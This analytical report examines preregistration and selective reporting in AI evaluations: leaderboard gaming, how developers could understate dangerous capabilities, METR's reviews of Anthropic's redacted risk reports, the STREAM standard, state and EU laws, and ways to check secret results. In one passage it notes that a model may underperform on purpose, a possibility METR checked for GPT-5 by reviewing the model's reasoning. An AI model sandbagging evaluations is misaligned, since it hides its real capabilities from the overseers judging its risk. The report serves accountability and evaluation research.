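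Some of the hacks in the food-diary task were probably luck. A model that guessed at random would favour the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. In the published results, 24% of all valid runs on this task reached 53%, compared with 27% of runs where the same configuration had reached it on the previous model. Success on one model therefore barely predicted success on the next. This counts in the method's favour, because searching beforehand gave the researcher hardly any advantage. But preregistration doesn't reduce the ordinary rate of false positives, which is high with a threshold as low as 53%. In the peer-review task, 12% of all valid runs were hacks, compared with 26% after an earlier success, so some of the manipulation did carry over.

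Preregistration protects against false results because the researcher commits to one configuration beforehand. Waiting for a newer model would not be enough by itself. Five of the 22 runs on Grok 4.20 crossed a threshold, so a researcher free to try different configurations on that model could still have found a false result. Committing beforehand also seems to have few drawbacks. When Thomas and colleagues built real effects into the food-diary data, tests on the next model detected them about as often as repeat tests on the same model, and the median wait for a new model was 10.3 days.

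Researchers could still register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF makes registrations public after a delay. Neither rule would stop someone who spreads different plans across several sites.

### What developers need instead

Developers, and any partners with early access, have a model for weeks or months before its release, so they can test it before registering an evaluation plan. The evaluation therefore has to use questions that are new to them.

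An outside tester can provide questions the developer has not seen. The developer registers the plan and hands over a frozen model, and only then does the tester write the questions or draw them at random from a large private pool. The tester runs the test once and publishes the result. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record the questions, so the tester needs new ones for the next round. Someone should also check that the released model is the one that was tested. On Arena, new votes serve the same purpose as new questions.

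A developer could still hire three testers and name only the one with the best result. To prevent this, each tester could register the job publicly before starting, and the contract should let the tester publish the result, whatever it is. Testers who depend on developers for income may find it hard to insist on this.

### How common preregistration and full reporting are

Nobody appears to have counted how many AI evaluations are preregistered, but the practice seems rare. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) found that the term hardly appeared in the main archive of language-technology papers. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) report in *Reproducibility* that AI research venues still didn't require preregistration, and that the 2020 and 2021 NeurIPS workshops on it had attracted few papers. But the practice shows signs of growth. Several of the studies described above preregistered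 their plans in 2026, and Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute also uses preregistration.

There is better evidence on how fully testers report their results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped these by model, benchmark and type of score, and found that 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, usually the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, they had reports from both the developer and an outsider. The developers' reports gave none of these settings, and the outsiders' gave 16.6% of them.

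For 98.2% of pairs, only one party reported a score, so readers had nothing to compare it with. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in about half the cases. For example, one source gave a Llama 3.2 model 20.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and another gave it 61.8%.

The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for, mostly because their database had a detailed description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for documentation and the rest scored 11%. Some of the missing information may exist elsewhere.

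The database has a field for links to preregistrations, but 0.0% of benchmarks had such a link. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left commitments made before a test out of the study's scope, so this figure does not show that nobody preregisters.

### Exploratory and confirmatory tests

Developers who build models by trial and error don't need to register every test. *Preregistering NLP Research* explains that only confirmatory tests need a registered plan. A confirmatory test uses new data to check a claim that the tester fixed beforehand, while an exploratory test looks for patterns and ideas. Leech and colleagues also point out that evaluations are easier to preregister than model design, which is less predictable.

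If tuning is part of the test, the developer can register the tuning method instead of the final settings, as *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes. Vaccaro also allows plans in stages, with the rules for moving between stages fixed in advance. For example, if a model scores above 90% in the pilot, the tester switches to a reserve set of harder questions.

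A plan can also become outdated, for example if a rival updates its model or a provider withdraws the planned version. The tester can include a rule for these cases, such as using the oldest version still available. If something unforeseen happens before anyone has seen results, a dated amendment does little harm. A change made after seeing results may still be sensible, but readers should treat the new analysis as exploratory.

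Exploration leads to many discoveries, and preregistration could discourage it. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) warns that if registration becomes prestigious, supervisors may steer students towards confirmatory studies. This is a real risk where journals or conferences reward registration for its own sake. They can reduce it by accepting exploratory work that is clearly labelled as such. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) reports two unexpected problems with its methods that emerged after its plan was registered, and labels every later analysis exploratory.

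*Position* (2024) argues that most experiments in machine learning are exploratory but that researchers present them as confirmatory, and that trying variants of a method largely invalidates later significance tests. The same problem arises when a developer tries 27 variants on Arena. The developer can still run those tests and learn a lot from them, but to claim that the best variant beats a rival, it needs another test, planned in advance and run on data it did not use to choose the variant.

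## How dangerous-capability results can be reported selectively

Preregistration works the same way for every kind of evaluation, but readers of a dangerous-capability evaluation need to watch for results that understate a model's ability. A developer can understate it by stopping the tests too early or by presenting a weak attempt as the most the model can do. The best of many tries overstates a model's ability on a leaderboard, but in a safety test it is often the figure that readers need, because someone who wants to misuse a model can also try many times and may have to succeed only once.

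### A model just over the danger line

Suppose a developer tests its model on 40 hacking tasks and has promised extra safeguards if the model solves at least 25% of them. The model's true success rate is 30%, so it needs the safeguards. But with only 40 tasks, the score from one run has a standard error of 7.2 percentage points, and the model has about a 20% chance of scoring below 25%.

If the developer makes five equal, independent runs, the lowest score will average about 22%. This is the same calculation as for leaderboards, except that it finds the expected minimum instead of the expected maximum. The table compares five figures that the developer could publish.

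| Published figure | Average value | Chance of falling below 25% |
|---|---|---|
| A single run | 30% | 20% |
| The average of five runs | 30% | 5% |
| The lowest of five runs | 22% | 66% |
| The highest of five runs | 39% | Less than 0.1% |
| Share of tasks solved at least once in five runs | 83% | Close to zero |

The last row assumes that the model has a 30% chance of solving each task on every run. If it instead always solves the same 12 tasks and always fails the other 28, all five figures will be exactly 30%. Real task sets fall between these extremes, so a reader needs the results for each task, rather than only the average, to work out what a persistent user would achieve.

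The share of tasks a model solves at least once in repeated attempts is the right figure when a misuser can recognise success and retry easily. A hacker, for example, can usually see within minutes whether an attack has worked. The success rate on a single attempt matters more for someone growing a virus, who may wait weeks to learn that a step failed and may not know which of five suggested protocols was correct.

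The winner's curse still applies. The highest of five runs is about 9 points too high as an estimate of how often the model succeeds on one attempt, though in a safety test this error is on the cautious side.

### Where selection can enter

A developer can make a model look safer without hiding any runs, because many earlier choices also affect the result.

| Choice | How it can make the model look safer |
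|---|---|
| Which tests to run | Leave out those most likely to reveal a danger |
| Which version to test | Test an early version that is weaker than the final one |
| How much elicitation to do | Stop after simple prompts, without better tools or fine-tuning |
| How many attempts count | Report one try when a misuser could make many |
| Which comparison group to use | Compare the model's users with people who already have good help |
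| When and how to interpret the threshold | Settle what it means only after seeing the results |
| Whether to publish at all | Release or use the model without a model report |

Outsiders can sometimes document selective testing or reporting but can rarely establish the motive. Mahajan's forum post on the system card for Claude Opus 5 describes one case. Opus 5 matched or beat a stronger model, Mythos 5, on nearly every automated biology benchmark. Anthropic, which develops both, did not run the slower tests with human participants for lack of time. It still judged Opus 5 probably less dangerous, partly because an early checkpoint (a version saved during training) had done worse on one long biology task. Mahajan agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but considers it too confident for the evidence. Lack of time is a plausible reason for skipping the tests, but the gap in the evidence is the same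 whatever the reason.

Elicitation also takes time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. It disclosed that it had worked quickly with simple software tools and that more effort would probably have raised the scores. For GPT-5 that summer, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. A model may also underperform on purpose, but METR considered this unlikely for GPT-5, partly because of an automated review of the model's reasoning.

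It is harder to find a real example of a developer changing the number of attempts after seeing the results, because the change might leave no public trace. The effect could be large, since a developer in the example above could truthfully publish either 30% or 83%.

Sometimes a developer publishes no report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and told the news site TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model. Outside reviews can also go unpublished. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a company has this right, readers of published reviews can't tell whether the company blocked a less favorable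 one.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic, discussed below, provide examples for the comparison group and the threshold.

### Under-reporting of drug harms

Drug companies face a similar incentive when they report side effects. Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies of Health Care Interventions*, reviewed 28 studies. Some of these compared journal articles with unpublished documents, such as company reports, about the same trials. A median of 46% of the published documents contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones.

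In the eleven studies that counted individual adverse events, someone who read only the published versions would have missed between 43% and 100% of the events, with a median of 64%. Golder and colleagues also found 20 pooled analyses that researchers had calculated with and without unpublished data. Adding the unpublished data made 15 of them more precise but in most cases did not markedly change the direction or statistical significance of the risk.

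*Selective Reporting Bias of Harm Outcomes Within Studies* (Saini, Loke and colleagues, 2014) examined how selective reporting of harms affects systematic reviews, which collect all the trials on a question. Of 92 reviews from the Cochrane Library, 79 (86%) did not have full data on their main harm from every eligible study. The researchers then read a sample of 393 studies that had not reported that harm, and suspected selective reporting in 248 of them (63%). This is weaker evidence than a comparison with a company's own files, because the people who ran some of those studies may never have measured the harm.

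Journal articles are short, so part of the gap may exist because authors left out side effects to save space, not because the results were unwelcome. Lack of space is a poor excuse for AI developers, whose model reports can run to hundreds of pages. A heart attack during a clinical trial will often leave a record even if the researchers weren't looking for heart problems, but a model's ability to help with a weapon may leave none until someone tests for it. Even full access to a developer's files would therefore not show readers a danger that nobody looked for.

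### What a null result can rule out

A developer may treat "no significant difference" as evidence that a model is safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on how large an effect the test could have missed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, for example, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a test they ran in the summer of 2025. They randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic code.

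The researchers preregistered the trial and registered the statistical analysis plan before the group assignments were revealed. The primary outcome was completion of the core set of tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference of −1.4 percentage points was not significant.

A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points. The trial is therefore good evidence against a gain of, say, 15 points, but it can't exclude a gain of 6.6 points, which would double the internet group's success rate. As a ratio, the interval is about 0.2 to 2.8, so even a near tripling is compatible with the data. AI help would have had to raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 22% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

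Hardly anyone in either group completed all the required tasks, so the trial provided little information about completion. The results for individual tasks are more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in cell culture, which 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group completed. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this exploratory analysis after seeing the data and disclosed that they had.

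A developer that wanted to reassure people could quote only the first result, and a critic only the second. Hong and colleagues reported both, and preregistration shows which was the planned test. But a preregistered outcome can still be insensitive. A developer could commit in advance to a task so difficult that nobody completes it with or without AI, and then truthfully report no difference. Before the test, designers should state the smallest effect that would worry them and check that they have enough participants to detect it. Readers can then see whether the interval excludes that effect.

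The result also applies only to the models that the novices used. Developers have released much stronger ones since mid-2025, and a null result for an older model is weak evidence about its successors.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Dangerous capabilities also include the ability to speed up AI research itself, because progress could then outrun work on safeguards. Anthropic assesses this ability in periodic risk reports, where a low figure is reassuring. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*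 adds that the report drew heavily on evidence the public could not see, including Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

In August 2026, Anthropic published another report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarised the company's public position that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

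METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

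#### The estimate of about two

METR published that review on 5 November together with a broader study of Anthropic's progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff had worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

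Part of the evidence came from an index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate also depended on the comparison group, falling to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. METR published both estimates, so readers can judge the comparison. The choice of Anthropic models made a smaller difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models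 raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who track only public releases would therefore have estimated a somewhat smaller speed-up.

#### The redactions and Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's agreement with METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information and let METR disclose that it had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

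Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions on X for the same reason. As Brinsa recounts, McCandlish also agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

Such extensive redaction is not inevitable. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report* that, apart from exceptions it points out, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. However, that study dealt with a different risk and may have needed fewer commercial secrets as evidence.

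METR takes no payment from the companies, but it depends on them for access and acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed that person's work.

#### What counts as crossing the threshold

The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company changed its threshold for automated AI research between the February and August reports. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the version in force from July is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

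In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought the same evidence showed that the company had already crossed it.

People could reasonably disagree about how to apply the definition. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the threshold refers to overall progress. METR's reference period, March 2024 to October 2025, may also differ from the fastest sustained period before AI helped. Anthropic changed the definition before the report appeared, but it already had internal data on its progress by then. This does not prove selection, but readers would need the reasons for the change and the result under the old definition to know whether the change mattered.

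#### Error, caution or selection

Simple error is one of three possible explanations for the gap between Anthropic's public and private wording in August. An estimate of 1.97 is below two, and the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI was speeding up their work. But error doesn't explain why Anthropic expressed a doubt in private and left it out of the public version.

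Caution is a second possibility. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, so it may have been reluctant to announce a doubling it could not support. It also had secrets to protect, which is a good explanation for removing training data and forecasts. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for omitting a sentence about whether the total might exceed two, because that sentence would tell a competitor little about how to build a better model.

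The third possibility is selection, in which Anthropic left the doubt out because it was unwelcome. The change made the public version more reassuring, as one would expect from selection, but a single change is weak evidence. Anthropic also invited METR in and let it publish an unfavourable verdict. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose, though only on the presumption that it was not leaving out the worst. A low figure was also not convenient for every purpose, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and some investors might have welcomed faster progress.

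Someone with access to both versions could test whether Anthropic was only protecting secrets or was reporting selectively by listing every passage it removed or softened and classifying each as alarming or reassuring. If Anthropic was only protecting secrets, it should have removed alarming and reassuring passages at similar rates, provided they were equally sensitive. If it was reporting selectively, it should have removed alarming passages at a higher rate. Some passages would be hard to classify, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

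## Making dangerous-capability reports complete and checkable

People who write or review model reports need to ask separately whether the developer recorded every test it ran and how much of that record it can safely publish. A developer can keep a dangerous laboratory protocol secret and still report how many biology tests it ran. Current standards have detailed rules for describing published tests but few for listing the tests a developer leaves out.

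### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks. For experiments with human participants, they refer evaluators to medical guidelines such as SPIRIT and CONSORT.

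STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion, a report earns half a point if it meets the minimum, or a full point if it also includes all or most of the further details. The table gives one example from each group.

| Group | Criteria | Example of a minimum | What full credit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability | The score ranges that would show this, and whether the developer set them before the test |
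| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions used | The size of the original test and how the developer chose a subset |
| Elicitation | 3 | A list of methods, including prompts, tools and sampling | Detailed settings, resource limits and any fine-tuning data |
| Performance | 3 | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Comparison with people | 5 | The number of participants and their qualifications | How the evaluators recruited them |
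| Interpretation | 5 | What results would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer preregistered this |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and those for tests graded by another AI model, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The information must be in the model report itself, even if the benchmark's designers have published it elsewhere. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

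The performance criteria make it harder for a developer to report only a favorable figure. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and highest scores to be the most useful in most cases, because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. A developer must also report any tests run under conditions that differ in important ways, such as with fewer safeguards, or state that it ran none.

STREAM's main weakness against selective reporting is that graders score the tests that appear in the report. If a developer runs six biology tests and leaves out the most alarming one, the other five can still earn full marks. One interpretation criterion requires the report to describe any other important evidence for full credit, but readers would have no list to check that description against. As a warning to AI developers, McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which they say obscured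 worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Someone who judged only the published tests might miss a similar omission.

A high score also doesn't mean that the model is safe or that the tests were good, since a developer can fully describe a badly designed test.

### The result that would have changed the conclusion

One of the interpretation criteria requires a developer, at minimum, to state what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion about risk. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it preregistered this, publicly or with a credible third party. It can still change its interpretation afterwards if it acknowledges the change.

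In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer tells the British and American government institutes before testing that it will move the model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. The conditions include the model beating the average human expert on at least two benchmarks and novices gaining at least 30 percentage points with the model's help.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 shows why such a statement matters. In the case Mahajan describes, Anthropic judged the model probably less dangerous than Mythos 5, partly because an early checkpoint had done worse on one long biology task.

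This reason alone would not meet the minimum, because it explains the conclusion without giving a result that would have reversed it. Anthropic could meet the minimum by adding, for example, that it would have treated the models as equally dangerous if the checkpoint had come within five points of Mythos 5 on the long task. For full credit, it would also have to say whether it had recorded this rule before running the task. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether Anthropic had planned to give the long task so much weight or did so because the result was lower. If Anthropic ran the task only on the early checkpoint, a separate criterion would also require it to estimate how much weaker that checkpoint was than the released model.

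Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closer to meeting the rule because it sets a figure, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. But a figure is not enough if people can't agree on how to measure it, as Cotra's disagreement with the company in November showed.

### How three model reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. For their best-documented tests, the reports at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI's o3, 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

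For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully, so the developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. No report met any of the other seven, which included example questions, a sufficiently detailed account of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have changed the conclusion.

A test's format can hide a model's progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory procedures. These scores gave readers the impression that o3 had not improved on o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder version in which a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so this is not evidence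 that OpenAI chose the format to get a reassuring result.

The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison is unfair to them.

All three graders helped write STREAM, and the developers published their reports before STREAM existed. The graders sent their assessments to the companies for comment and deliberately chose companies that disclosed more than most. The grades are therefore useful for identifying gaps in early reports, but they are weak evidence about reports from 2026.

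The graders also found that some developers already had part of what the falsification rule requires. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark. Reed and colleagues recommend that developers publish which results would indicate a substantially higher risk, without promising to apply these criteria mechanically. This is a sensible compromise, because developers could still use their judgement but would have to explain a change of mind in public.

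### What government evaluators recommend sharing

The Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or AAIMES Network, brings together government bodies that test AI. AAIMES Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is mainly about running automated capability tests, while a post from Canada's industry ministry, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, covers reporting. It recommends that evaluators disclose at least:

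- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents
- what they measured and how
- the exact model or system and its settings
- the uncertainty and limits of the result
- any conflicts of interest

The post also advises evaluators to explain whether a test represents one attempt or hundreds.

ISED recommends "selective disclosure" of sensitive details, such as datasets about weapons, methods for getting past safeguards, and questions that could leak into training data. Evaluators would share different amounts with the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. This need not cause reporting bias if evaluators withhold details because they are dangerous rather than because the result is unwelcome.

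That distinction is harder to maintain under the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a proposal from an industry group of leading AI developers. The proposal also has three levels: public, trusted networks and private. Key high-level findings normally belong in the public level, but according to a note, the level "may differ based on the results of the evaluation".

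A developer can have good reasons to keep alarming results private, since publishing a test that reveals a working route to a weapon is more hazardous than publishing one that finds nothing. But the public would then see a biased selection of results. If three of ten tests gave alarming results and the developer moved all three to a private level, every published result would be reassuring. The developer can reduce this bias by assigning each test to a level before running it. If a result later proves too dangerous to publish, the developer can leave the test on the public list and mark its result as withheld.

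### What the law requires

#### The European Union

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that could pose risks on a very large scale. Developers that sign it must write a framework describing and justifying the levels of risk they will accept. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, these levels must be measurable and defined by what a model can do.

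Developers must confirm the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. They must also record how and why they make any later change. But a developer may have most of its test results two weeks before a release, so the deadline alone does not ensure that it chose the risk levels before seeing those results.

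Before release, a developer must also submit a detailed Model Report covering its risk analysis and any external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the public gets only a summary.

#### California and New York

California's law applies most of its duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results by the time they release a model. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. The bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

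A developer may redact trade secrets and details that could harm security or public safety. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. As worded, the five-year rule covers only information removed from a document, so it would not require a developer to keep the results of a test it never mentioned.

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same rules for summaries, redactions and thresholds. In both states, a developer sets its own thresholds and must comply with its published framework. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore still move a threshold after seeing the results, although the change will be visible.

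Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban could deter a developer from publishing the lowest of five runs as if it were the only one, but bad faith would be hard to prove without the other four results.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account of tests | A detailed Model Report for the regulator | Summaries of assessments and results, without a full list of tests | As in California |
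| Keeping results | The regulator receives the Model Report | Five years for redacted information | As in California |
| Thresholds | Measurable risk levels, confirmed at least two weeks before release | The developer's own, with published reasons for changes | As in California |
| Access for outsiders | AI Office sees the unredacted framework; public sees summaries | No general access to test data; confidential summaries about internal use go to the state | As in California |
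| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act as adopted | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcement | Powers due from 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | From January 2027 |

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU penalty would be about $300 million, while a $1 million fine would be 0.01% of revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York originally allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, but lawmakers cut both by 90%.

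New York cannot punish anyone until enforcement begins in January 2027. California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties since the start of 2026. In the EU, the Commission's powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls were due to begin in August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The US law on reporting trial results shows that a large maximum fine achieves little if the regulator never imposes it.

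New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the amended law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If that power extends to the content of reports, the department could require a count of all tests without publishing dangerous details.

### Four ways to check secret results

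A full report on testing a model's weapons capabilities might include the prompts that worked, the steps the model got right and the safeguards it evaded. Publishing these could help someone commit a crime, which published drug trial results seldom do. Details of how testers elicited the capabilities could also help a competitor build a better model. Drug companies also have trade secrets to protect. Four designs let outsiders check for selective reporting without making everything public.

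#### A sealed plan with a public time stamp

The developer writes its plan before testing and publishes only a hash of it until it can safely show the plan to the public or a reviewer. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* used a hash for its plan, though it studied rankings rather than dangerous capabilities. The closest medical practice is registering a trial before it begins, but anyone can read that registration.

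An outsider could work out the contents of a sealed plan if it follows a known template and the only secret is a whole-number threshold between 0% and 100%. They could hash all 101 possible versions and find the one that matches the published hash. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this. A developer could also seal ten plans and open only the one that suits its results, so it should number its plans and account for each one by a fixed date.

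#### A regulator with the full file

This design copies the FDA's approval files. The EU has adopted part of it by requiring unredacted frameworks and Model Reports. California's Office of Emergency Services will hold less information, because developers send it summaries of risks from internal use rather than the underlying data.

A regulator can compare a developer's public report with the private version and demand corrections. But outside researchers found the bias in antidepressant trials because they could eventually read the FDA's reviews. If an AI regulator never publishes its findings, the public has to trust that it made the comparison. The regulator could at least publish the number of tests in each file and how many had results that the developer left out of its public report.

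#### An outside reviewer with deep access

In some clinical trials, a data monitoring committee of independent experts sees confidential results while the trial is running. METR's work inside Anthropic is the closest AI equivalent described so far, although Anthropic controlled which non-public evidence METR could publish.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend a narrower version. If a developer has to leave out sensitive details, it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and prints that party's statement in its report. This works well for checking a specific claim, such as that testers used the best available elicitation methods, but less well for finding missing tests, because the reviewer sees only what the developer provides. To find missing tests, a reviewer needs the computing logs and the right to question staff.

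#### A public list with some results withheld

The developer lists every test before running it, with its broad subject and planned date, and later adds the result or marks it as withheld. Medical registries work similarly. Neither STREAM nor the two American laws require such a list for AI tests.

The entries can be vague enough to be safe. An attacker would learn almost nothing from "Biology test 7, laboratory troubleshooting, 200 questions." A developer might worry that rivals will learn which abilities it considers important, but it could publish the number of entries immediately and the descriptions later.

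Its weakness is that a dishonest developer could run a test before listing it or never list it, so the designs work better together. Suppose a developer lists 14 biology tests, publishes nine results and withholds five. A reviewer reads all 14, finds a fifteenth test in the computing logs and asks for an explanation. The regulator keeps the full results. The public learns that there were 15 tests, that five of the listed results are secret and whether the reviewer agrees with the developer's conclusion, but sees no dangerous details.

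| Design | What the public can check | Medical model | Use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed plan | That the plan did not change after its date | Registration before a trial | Used in a 2026 study of rankings |
| Regulator's file | Little, unless the regulator publishes findings | FDA approval files | Partly adopted in the EU |
| Outside reviewer | The reviewer's conclusions and any disclosed limits on them | Data monitoring committee | METR's work at Anthropic |
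| Public list | Which listed tests have no published result | Trial registry | Not required by STREAM or the American state laws |

### A checklist for complete records and safe publication

A developer should first make the complete record, then decide item by item what the public version can include. Someone judging the report can use the same table to tell a justified redaction from a missing item.

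| Item | Complete record | Public report |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Every test started, with dates, repeats and abandoned runs | The number and broad subject of all tests, including those with withheld results |
| Model versions | Exact identifiers and active safeguards for each test | Which versions the developer tested and how they differ from the released one |
| Plan | Thresholds, number of attempts and the result that would change the conclusion, all dated before the test | The plan itself, or a hash and the date when the developer will open it |
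| Elicitation | Full prompts, tools, fine-tuning data and staff hours | General methods and effort, with an outsider's statement about anything secret |
| Questions | All questions, answers and grading instructions | How experts wrote and checked them, with one example, redacted if necessary |
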